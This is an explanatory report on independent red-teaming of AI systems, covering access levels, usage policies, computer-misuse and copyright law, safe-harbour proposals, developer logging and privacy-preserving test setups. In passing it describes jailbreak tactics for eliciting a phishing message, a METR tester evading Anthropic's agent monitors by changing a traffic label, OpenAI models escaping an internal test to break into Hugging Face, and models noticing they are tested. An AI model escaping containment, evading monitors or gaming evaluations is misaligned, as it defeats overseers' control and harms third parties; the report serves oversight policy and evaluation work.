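# Testing AI Systems Without the Developer Present: Permission, Notice, Observation and Access

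## What it means to test an AI system without its developer watching

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, misbehave or break its own rules in order to find its weaknesses. The developer, the company that built the system and usually runs it on its own servers, does much of this testing itself. Outsiders also do it, often with nobody from the developer present. Whether they may test without the developer present, and how much the developer can see or demand to see, depends on how they access the system and on whether they are volunteers, invited guests, inspectors or opponents in a lawsuit.

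A tester might ask a chatbot to write a text message that looks as if it came from a bank and tells the reader to confirm a password. If the chatbot refuses because its rules forbid it to help with fraud, the tester might say the message is for a staff training course, ask for it one harmless-looking sentence at a time, or switch to another language. If one of these attempts works, the tester records the exact wording, because nobody can reproduce the failure without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable ("frontier") models, counts slow multi-turn conversations and reworded requests among the usual techniques. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili for an international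 exercise in 2025.

### Who the testers are and what they can reach

An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests the system but is not employed by the developer. Some are specialist nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research. Others are commercial firms; Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture beside METR. Governments also run testing institutes, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the British and American ones with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Academics test systems too, often through the public product that any customer uses. Litigants may also do so; for example, a family suing over a chatbot's advice may ask an expert to put the same questions to it again.

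Evaluators from outside the developer are not necessarily independent. Adan and colleagues call evaluators independent only if they can choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. They found no record that Kenya ran any of the models in the 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK. In the twelve African projects they studied, teams that designed a test but relied on others for infrastructure were at most partially independent. METR, a nonprofit, also relies on others, but to a lesser degree. It states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model).

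How the tester reaches the model matters at least as much. A model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers that training produces. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers and its weights are private, so every question a tester asks passes through the developer. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can copy it and run it themselves. The developer cannot see, slow down or cut off a test run this way. Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models largely outside their auditing proposal, partly because the access problems it tackles do not always arise with them.

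Testing an open-weight model can still mean using another party's servers, because many companies offer these models as an online service. A result from the weights alone also does not automatically apply to a commercial product, which may add filters and standing instructions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version, components and conditions that the evaluator examined.

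Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it on new examples. Writers use "grey-box" for what lies between, but they disagree on what it covers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses it for access to logs, standing instructions and records of an AI agent's actions, but not the model's weights. The same paper's typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident and may see no more than a customer does.

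Even with black-box access, a developer may give the tester a version of the model that does not refuse requests, so that the tester can see what it can do without its safeguards. A tester who has only the public product often cannot tell whether the model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it, and limits on the number of questions may leave too few answers for sound statistics. Testers also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

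For a private hosted model, testing anything beyond the public product requires the developer's cooperation, which usually brings some observation. An evaluator who refuses to be watched can therefore miss flaws that only this access would reveal. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting altered the label, and the traffic then bypassed the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and questioning the public chatbot would not have revealed it.

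Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general case for embedded assessments, in which outsiders get access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it has been preparing to work inside AI companies itself, but METR's finding at Anthropic also supports it.

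### The forms that observation can take

Observation covers any way a developer learns what a tester does, the most visible being a staff member in the room. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026, and OpenAI had both accompanied on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Escorts are also common in other fields. American nuclear plants must escort every visitor inside their protected areas, and a state that receives international nuclear inspectors may send its own representatives with them.

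A camera or a window lets the developer's staff observe from a distance. They can see who is present and what each person handles, but they cannot as easily interrupt, overhear or start a conversation. This suits testing a physical object better than testing software, where almost everything of interest happens on a screen.

Whoever runs a hosted model can log the questions and answers on the server and read them the next day or a year later, so nobody has to watch the test as it happens.

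If a developer must approve a tester's software, or insists that testers use its laptops, it learns a good deal about the plan before the test begins and can rule parts of it out. In the summer exercise, the OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. Approval can also extend to people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that under OpenAI's later arrangements, the company in many cases approves each member of the research teams and chooses which of its employees they may speak to.

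Charnock and colleagues list several ways to review notes and drafts, including having lawyers check notes before the notes leave the building, having a neutral party hold them, and giving the developer a right to remove defined kinds of sensitive information from a report before publication. Such redactions leave readers wondering what was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, addressed this by stating that, apart from the places marked in the report, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

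"No observer present" can therefore mean that any one of these is absent while the others continue. A professor who questions a hosted chatbot from her office has no escort, no camera and nobody vetting her software, but the developer may still have a full record of what she typed. An evaluator with a non-logging guarantee, the developer's promise not to record or read what the evaluator sends to the model, may still have to submit a draft. Someone who runs published weights on a private machine avoids all of these forms of observation, at least until the results are published. The most visible observer may also not be the best informed, since an escort at the next desk may understand less of the test than an engineer who reads the logs a week later.

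### What each side stands to lose

Evaluators worry first that a developer who watches the tests will learn them. A company that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them, or fix the model's response to the one phrasing that failed without fixing the underlying weakness. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming for this reason, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to test again after a repair and check for related faults it may have caused. Advance notice carries a similar risk even if the questions stay secret. Charnock and colleagues note that a company with a predictable inspection date has time to curate documents and influence how its staff behave, although they add that surprise is less useful when the thing being tested is hard to manipulate.

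Influence over the findings is harder to see from outside. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. An evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of this one, even if nobody makes a threat. The summer exercise at OpenAI suggests that this pressure may affect how much detail the public receives. METR and Redwood found flaws, and the public learned of them, but OpenAI received a 61-page report while everyone else got a broad summary. Outsiders who test without an invitation also worry about direct retaliation. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

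The developer's fears are also reasonable. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on access levels, think a leak is unlikely but possible. The paper on embedded assessments argues that evaluators who must wait before joining a rival could in some respects pose less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

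Testing without the developer also raises a question of fairness. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and small changes in wording or settings can shift the result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. A developer that is told only the verdict cannot fix the fault or show that the tester made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues accept this point and would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no say over the conclusions.

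Tests can also harm bystanders. An attack on a live monitoring system may set off false alarms or disrupt other people's work, and an evaluator given a model without its safeguards could in principle misuse it. The developer's presence doesn't reliably prevent such harm, since the Hugging Face break-in grew out of OpenAI's own internal testing. Developers also worry about what happens to an evaluator's files, because a court can sometimes compel their disclosure. A company that volunteers for scrutiny takes on a risk it could have avoided by declining. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because scrutiny that could never embarrass anyone would provide no assurance.

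Some of these interests are compatible. An exact record of what the tester did helps both sides, because it protects the evaluator from accusations of going beyond what was permitted and lets the developer check the result. Sharing the prompts is harder, because the developer needs them to reproduce a failure but could also train against them. Whoever writes the rules has to decide when the developer gets the prompts and who holds them until then.

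### Three settings with different rules

In a private test, an outsider either works alone, through a public product or published weights, or tests by agreement with the developer. For hosted models, the company's terms of use and contracts supply most of the rules, because a developer has no general duty to give anyone access unless a statute or court order requires it. A statute may require the developer to accept a test. Illinois, for example, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. Lawmakers and regulators therefore have to settle what the tester can demand and what protection the company gets in return. In a lawsuit, the tester and the developer are opponents, and a judge has to make sure that each can examine and challenge the evidence that could decide the case.

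## Testing without the developer's permission

Anyone can open a chatbot account and start testing, but they must first accept the developer's terms, which usually forbid the tests most likely to find serious faults. A tester who runs those tests anyway risks losing the account. The risk of a lawsuit or criminal charge is harder to judge because it depends on the country, the method and what the model produces.

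### What the terms of use forbid

The tester who tries to make a chatbot write a text message that seems to come from a bank could break three rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. The policies ban using OpenAI's services for fraud, for "circumventing our safeguards" and for "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI doesn't define the last phrase, which it lists alongside weapons development and gambling. It does let customers use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, within limits meant to stop them from training rival models. Running a standard set of exam questions is therefore fine, but rewording a request for a phishing message until the model writes it almost certainly isn't. Many tests fall between these two. A researcher who wants to measure how often the model gives dangerous medical advice can't tell from the policy whether OpenAI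 would call that benchmarking or unsolicited safety testing.

OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The only example OpenAI gives is national security work.

The *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass Anthropic's guardrails intentionally "without prior authorization", including by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model breaks its own rules) or prompt injection (slipping instructions to the model, often inside a document it reads). Customers in some fields can apply for adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic names two programmes for this, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A researcher studying how the model talks to a suicidal teenager fits neither. Anthropic also permits security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. This covers someone who uses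 Claude to attack their own website, but someone attacking Claude itself still needs Anthropic's permission, for example through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting faults.

Google leaves more to its own judgement. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company "may" make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, so a researcher can't rely on one in advance. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the update as also allowing some journalistic and academic uses. But the policy's help page lists attempts to get around safety protections among the signs of misuse that Google's automated systems and human reviewers look for.

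Some clauses restrict a tester's methods, whatever the test is about. A sound test needs many questions, and sending them by hand is slow. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual accounts, prohibit extracting data or output automatically. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit scraping the service and generally allow automation only through an API key, which lets a program send questions directly to the model. A serious tester will therefore use the API, where a business contract applies. That contract may be no more permissive about attacks. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also barred API customers from bypassing its safety measures.

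The bans on building competing systems affect fewer testers. OpenAI applies its ban even to answers gathered during an evaluation, so a team that tests a model with permission and later trains a competing model on those answers would still break the rule. OpenAI also forbids bypassing safeguards to extract what it calls protected reasoning, so testers can't compare a model's hidden reasoning with its final answer under these terms.

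Anthropic's consumer terms contain a much broader restriction, which bars conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this could apply to someone whose accurate test results embarrass the company.

The usual penalty is loss of access. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or close the account, and it forbids banned users from returning through another account. OpenAI may also suspend or close accounts, and it lets users appeal. A ban can halt a researcher's other projects if they run on the same account. Adan and colleagues treat being able to run adversarial tests without risking one's access as part of an evaluator's independence, and testers on ordinary accounts cannot do this.

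The contracts also let developers claim money from users. Anthropic's consumer customers agree to cover its losses, including legal fees, from a breach or alleged breach of the terms. OpenAI asks only businesses and organizations to cover its losses, and only those from claims by third parties. A university that signed up in its own name would be included. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, but either side can ask a court for an order stopping unauthorized use of the service.

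### When breaking the terms could break the law

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime. The American law that testers worry about most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer could use the act to sue researchers for using a model in ways the developer did not intend, though they add that the legal analysis is complicated.

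The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because his job entitled him to use the database, even though his reason was improper. By analogy, a customer who is entitled to send messages to a chatbot does not exceed authorized access by sending one that the terms forbid. But the court left open whether contracts and policies can limit access or only technical barriers can, and a developer could argue that a safety filter is a technical barrier. Much probably depends on what the tester obtains. It is hard to see a jailbreak that produces an offensive poem as unauthorized access to a computer, but much easier if the jailbreak exposes another customer's files.

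In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using what is learned mainly to promote security or safety. The policy does not bind companies, which can still sue. It may also not cover much of what AI testers study, since a chatbot that gives racist advice or encourages self-harm may have no security flaw in the ordinary sense. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that existing law accommodates security testing of software, but that lawmakers need to cover bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs explicitly.

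Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Violators can face a civil suit, and a criminal charge if they act wilfully and for commercial gain. It isn't obvious that a chatbot's refusal counts as such a lock. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers have won one. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Office's advice, refused a similar exemption for research into bias and related faults in generative AI. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not remove them. If that is right, the decision hurt researchers less than it might seem, because a company could have closed their accounts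 even if they had won.

Under EU copyright rules, a person with the right to use a copy of a computer program may study and test how it works, and a contract cannot take that right away. This helps little with a hosted model, because the customer never receives a copy. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, like the American terms, ban reverse engineering except where local law allows it, but they make no such exception to the bans on bypassing safety measures and extracting output automatically. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU has already required the largest social media platforms to support independent research. That rule is a precedent for AI but does not create a right to attack chatbots, though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does contain a rule on retaliation against evaluators. In the UK, the Computer Misuse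 Act 1990 made it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorization, and Parliament passed it without a defence for research. A British tester therefore has more reason to get the developer's consent in writing.

It is hard to establish how often testers face legal action. The AI cases that Longpre and colleagues describe are mostly account suspensions. Their examples of legal threats come largely from older software research, apart from OpenAI's accusation that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT while preparing a lawsuit. At the 2024 workshop, Geiger said real examples of abandoned research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests advocates did not have many. But researchers who drop a project before starting it leave little evidence, so the shortage of examples doesn't show that fear of legal action is rare.

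### What researchers asked for and what companies offered

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. None of the seven offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Several protected people who reported conventional security faults, such as a way into someone else's account, but generally did not extend that protection to jailbreaks or harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, even when the researcher was criticizing them. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the reviewers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

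The reviewers also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the review, without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Researchers in his position can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and they struggle to start again when a company also blocks their credit cards and email addresses.

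This evidence has limits. The reviewers do this kind of testing themselves and stood to benefit from the protections they proposed. Much of their account of researchers' fears came from informal conversations with colleagues, which they acknowledge left out anyone who had been scared off altogether. They withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check them. They also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But the policies they quote were public and are enough to support the main finding that permission was narrow and depended on the company's goodwill.

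"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting faults. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waive any of its own terms that conflicted with the promise. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent and timely review of applications, and would not limit research merely because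 the results might hurt its interests.

Protection would depend on what researchers do rather than who employs them. They would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition to be that the company should not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. A researcher accused of breaking the rules could then defend their conduct in court.

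Companies adopted parts of this. After reading an early draft, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and some academic safety research, although the reviewers found the wording ambiguous. Klyman and colleagues report that Anthropic later created a bounty for new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions, in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if testers disclosed the results properly, but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for safe harbours, but in February 2025 Klyman and colleagues still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. As of late 2026, the general rules at OpenAI and Anthropic still require permission first. Researchers who rely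 on an exception have to check that it covers the exact system and kind of fault.

Companies give permission through bounties and access programmes, but on their own terms. A bounty for universal jailbreaks does not cover a study of how often a chatbot gives tenants poor legal advice. An access programme can provide free credits or deeper access to the model, but the company usually picks the participants. Longpre and colleagues heard that applicants to such programmes often got no reply, and that knowing people at OpenAI seemed to help.

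A tester who finds a fault also has to decide whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight shared reports with other organizations. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and a researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models had to file a separate report with each. After consulting 49 experts, the team built a single form that can send one report to several developers and databases, or produce a file for the researcher to send. The form makes responsible reporting easier, but it does not protect a researcher from the company that receives the report.

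### Whether a safe harbour would shelter misuse

The main objection to safe harbours is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. A person who wants instructions for making a nerve agent and a person testing whether the model will supply them may type the same words, and the company has to decide what to do before it knows which one it is dealing with.

Longpre and colleagues reply that their protections apply only after the fact, to people who can show that they followed the rules. Someone who sells a jailbreak or uses it for fraud has broken those rules, so the company can still sue. They also argue that bans on testing discourage honest researchers, who would report weaknesses, more than criminals, who would ignore the terms anyway.

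This reply works well for the legal promise. The company gives up little, because it keeps its claims against everyone who breaks the conditions, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter an anonymous attacker abroad. The reply works less well for accounts. Besides deterring misuse, suspending an account can stop someone partway through getting dangerous help, and a court's later finding of bad faith would not undo the harm. The research can also help criminals, whatever the researcher's motives, if the details come out before the company has a fix.

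In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of the technical safe harbour. They propose two ways to do it. Universities, government bodies or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but commit to a transparent appeal process, preferably with independent reviewers. The first option takes the decision away from the developer, but Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could still undermine it by accepting only a few friendly partners.

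The proposal covers every output that a company's usage policy forbids, from insults to weapons instructions, which is probably too broad for a single rule. A promise to restore accounts quickly would be enough for tests of bias, bad advice or offensive content, where wrongly protecting an account does limited damage. Vetting testers in advance seems justified for weapons and serious cyberattacks, where the harm from a mistake grows as models become more capable. Anthropic's programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences already work roughly this way, except that Anthropic decides who qualifies.

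### Testing published weights

These account rules cannot stop a tester who has downloaded the model. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent red-teaming focused on Meta's Llama models because researchers could attack them on their own machines without fear of a ban.

Published weights still come with a licence, which may restrict testing. Developers can download some of Google's health models, but the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bars users from trying to get around the safety filters or deliberately pushing the models, or models derived from them, into breaking the policy. Longpre and colleagues point to a clause in Meta's Llama 2 licence that can end a user's rights because of certain intellectual-property litigation. A developer who cannot see the test will find such terms much harder to enforce, but a tester who publishes the results also publishes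 evidence of the breach. A tester who rents a server to run the model must follow the server company's rules as well.

The criminal law applies wherever the model runs. In some countries it is illegal to knowingly generate certain material, even for a test, and sexual images of children are the clearest case. This is a practical danger when testing image and video generators. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on such material, and a researcher who attaches an example to a report could commit a further offence. A developer's safe harbour would not help, because a company can waive its right to sue but cannot stop a prosecution. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, provide legal protection for responsible testing of this kind.

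Testers also remain responsible for what the model does to others. Someone who gives a downloaded model internet access and tells it to look for weaknesses may end up breaking into a stranger's computer. Having the developer's permission, or not needing it, would not be a defense against the stranger's complaint.

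## What the developer sees when its staff are absent

A tester who can't download the model has less privacy, because the developer normally keeps a record of every question for about a month. Contracts and special equipment can hide part of the test, but developers have security reasons to resist these measures.

### What happens to one test prompt

Suppose a researcher uses a program to ask a hosted model, through its API, to write a text message that seems to come from a bank.

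The researcher's request carries her account's key, so the developer knows whose account sent it, when, and how heavily that account uses the service. OpenAI classes account details, billing information and usage statistics as "system data", which it treats separately from what customers write. System data also includes any template a customer supplies to set the format of the model's answers. A field named "victim_fooled" in the researcher's template could reveal something about her test even if OpenAI keeps none of her questions.

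The developer then stores the request and the answer. By default, OpenAI keeps both for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse, and for longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Some of the features most useful to a tester can keep data longer. OpenAI's tools for evaluating a model, retraining it and sending it questions in bulk store their data until the customer deletes it.

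Automatic classifiers, programs that score each exchange for signs of misuse, also check the request. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a normal storage limit of 30 days for API traffic. If the classifiers flag an exchange as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. These classifiers look for requests such as one for a fake bank message, so the developer may keep a red-teamer's most revealing prompts the longest.

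Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations it retains. When its automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. This protects ordinary customers from casual snooping, but it does less for someone whose work is meant to trigger the flags.

OpenAI keeps data beyond its 30-day limit when the law requires it to. In 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit made the company preserve records it would otherwise have deleted. Consumer accounts follow different rules, and Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user lets it train on them.

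These records would let a developer train on the test or patch only the request that worked, as evaluators fear. OpenAI promises not to train on API data unless the customer agrees, but an engineer who has read the researcher's text could still write similar examples. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team. Those models might then catch the researcher's wording, and a repeat of her test would show an improvement even if the chatbot was as willing as before to write scams.

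Because the key identifies her, the developer could also treat her account differently, for example by sending her questions to a more cautious version of the model or putting a stricter filter in front of it. The published policies are no evidence that any company does this to evaluators, but a tester who sees only the answers would find it hard to notice.

### Why Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had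 met the standard when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulators tested them again and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars' software recognized the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the full emissions controls only during it. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

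Exposing this required comparing a laboratory test, which the car's software could detect, with ordinary driving, which it could not recognize as a test. The researchers were not looking for cheating, and Volkswagen had no part in their road tests.

Volkswagen's software had to detect a test from its sensor readings, but the developer of a hosted model can identify an evaluator by looking up the account. An evaluator who wants to see how the model treats ordinary customers therefore needs an account that looks ordinary, and whether the developer keeps logs matters less. Logs matter more to an evaluator who wants to reuse the questions on the next model. A non-logging guarantee protects those questions, but the developer still knows that a test is taking place.

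Neither precaution helps if the model recognizes the test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. The clues in such cases come from the questions, so evaluators have to make the questions more realistic.

### Ways to limit what the developer sees

The simplest way to limit what the developer sees is for it to promise not to log the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute asked for such guarantees in 2024 so that evaluators could protect the integrity of their tests. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during testing, and acknowledged that it still had to work out how to tell companies enough to trust and act on its results without revealing its full method. A non-logging guarantee is easy to set up, but the evaluator usually can't inspect the servers, so a mistaken setting or a broken promise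 could go undetected.

Zero-retention accounts offer businesses a standard version of the same promise. OpenAI requires customers to get approval first. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company will not retain prompts or answers after processing a request, except images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The bulk, retraining and evaluation tools are not eligible. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it, which could include an evaluator's tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons.

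OpenAI has added an option, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across many exchanges while the text stays under the customer's control. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. They could learn that the researcher's account had probably been trying to produce a scam message, but not how she worded it.

Anthropic is stricter with its strongest models. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families on every platform that offers them. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable without retention, but only for their own internal business applications, which may not cover testing the model for a public report. The classifiers that check requests as they arrive still apply to these customers. A replacement scheme is due in phases from autumn 2026. According to Help Net Security's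 *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the logs can sit in the customer's own cloud storage and the alerts go to the customer, with nobody at Anthropic reading them.

A neutral host would run the model for both sides and keep the developer from seeing the tester's questions. Large cloud companies already host other firms' models, but they aren't necessarily neutral. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, required customers to agree to share data with the model's provider before using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to AWS documentation. A neutral host would need a contract that forbids such sharing, and the developer would have to trust the host with the model's weights.

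Secure rooms mainly protect the developer. Evaluators come to a controlled site, use approved machines and leave with only what the rules allow. Whether the room also keeps the evaluator's questions private depends on who runs its computers. Courts sometimes order similar rooms for confidential evidence. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work for tests that examine a model's internals, because working there gives the most control over weights and training data. They consider mandatory inspections across borders unfeasible for now, since governments may fear espionage and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they suggest voluntary visits in the meantime.

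Encrypted computing could protect both sides. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose owner cannot see the data inside it. The developer could load the weights and the evaluator the questions, and neither would see the other's data. Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves the most promising technical way to keep such inputs private, and judged homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, far from ready for modern language models. They did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, but this is probably less doubtful now that Nvidia's recent data-centre chips offer a protected mode for large workloads. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and a highly skilled attacker may infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

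Testing is most private when the evaluator runs its own copy of the model, but this takes powerful computers, and a leak of the weights cannot be undone. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the full weights on a file-sharing network.

| Method | What the developer can still see | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-logging guarantee | The account, and when and how much it is used | The developer can't investigate misuse or reproduce a failure by itself | The evaluator can't check that the promise holds |
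| Zero-retention account | Account data, and sometimes the type and severity of an alert | Approval, and fewer features | The developer withdraws it, or excludes its strongest models |
| Neutral host | Whatever the host's contract lets it share | Someone else must hold the weights | The host shares data with the developer or loses the weights |
| Secure room | Who came and when, and possibly everything done on its machines | Travel, staff time and limited tools | The developer controls the equipment |
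| Encrypted computing | That a test took place, and any agreed results | Complex setup, with all parties available at once | Flaws in the hardware or software expose secrets |
| Evaluator's own copy | Only what the evaluator shares | Powerful computers and strong security | The weights leak, or the copy differs from the product |

### The security case for keeping logs

Developers have good reason to keep logs, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question might look harmless by itself. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes her account and a statement from Anthropic, which expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to threaten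 its business but considered it essential for detecting such attacks. Limiting access to the logs may also weaken detection. Microsoft warns that its abuse monitoring may be less accurate without human review.

The danger grows when the evaluator has unusual access. A thief who steals the key to a model without safeguards gets a tool that may help with cyberattacks or weapons, and the theft may go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring the traffic. The evaluator may also become a target because of what its transcripts contain.

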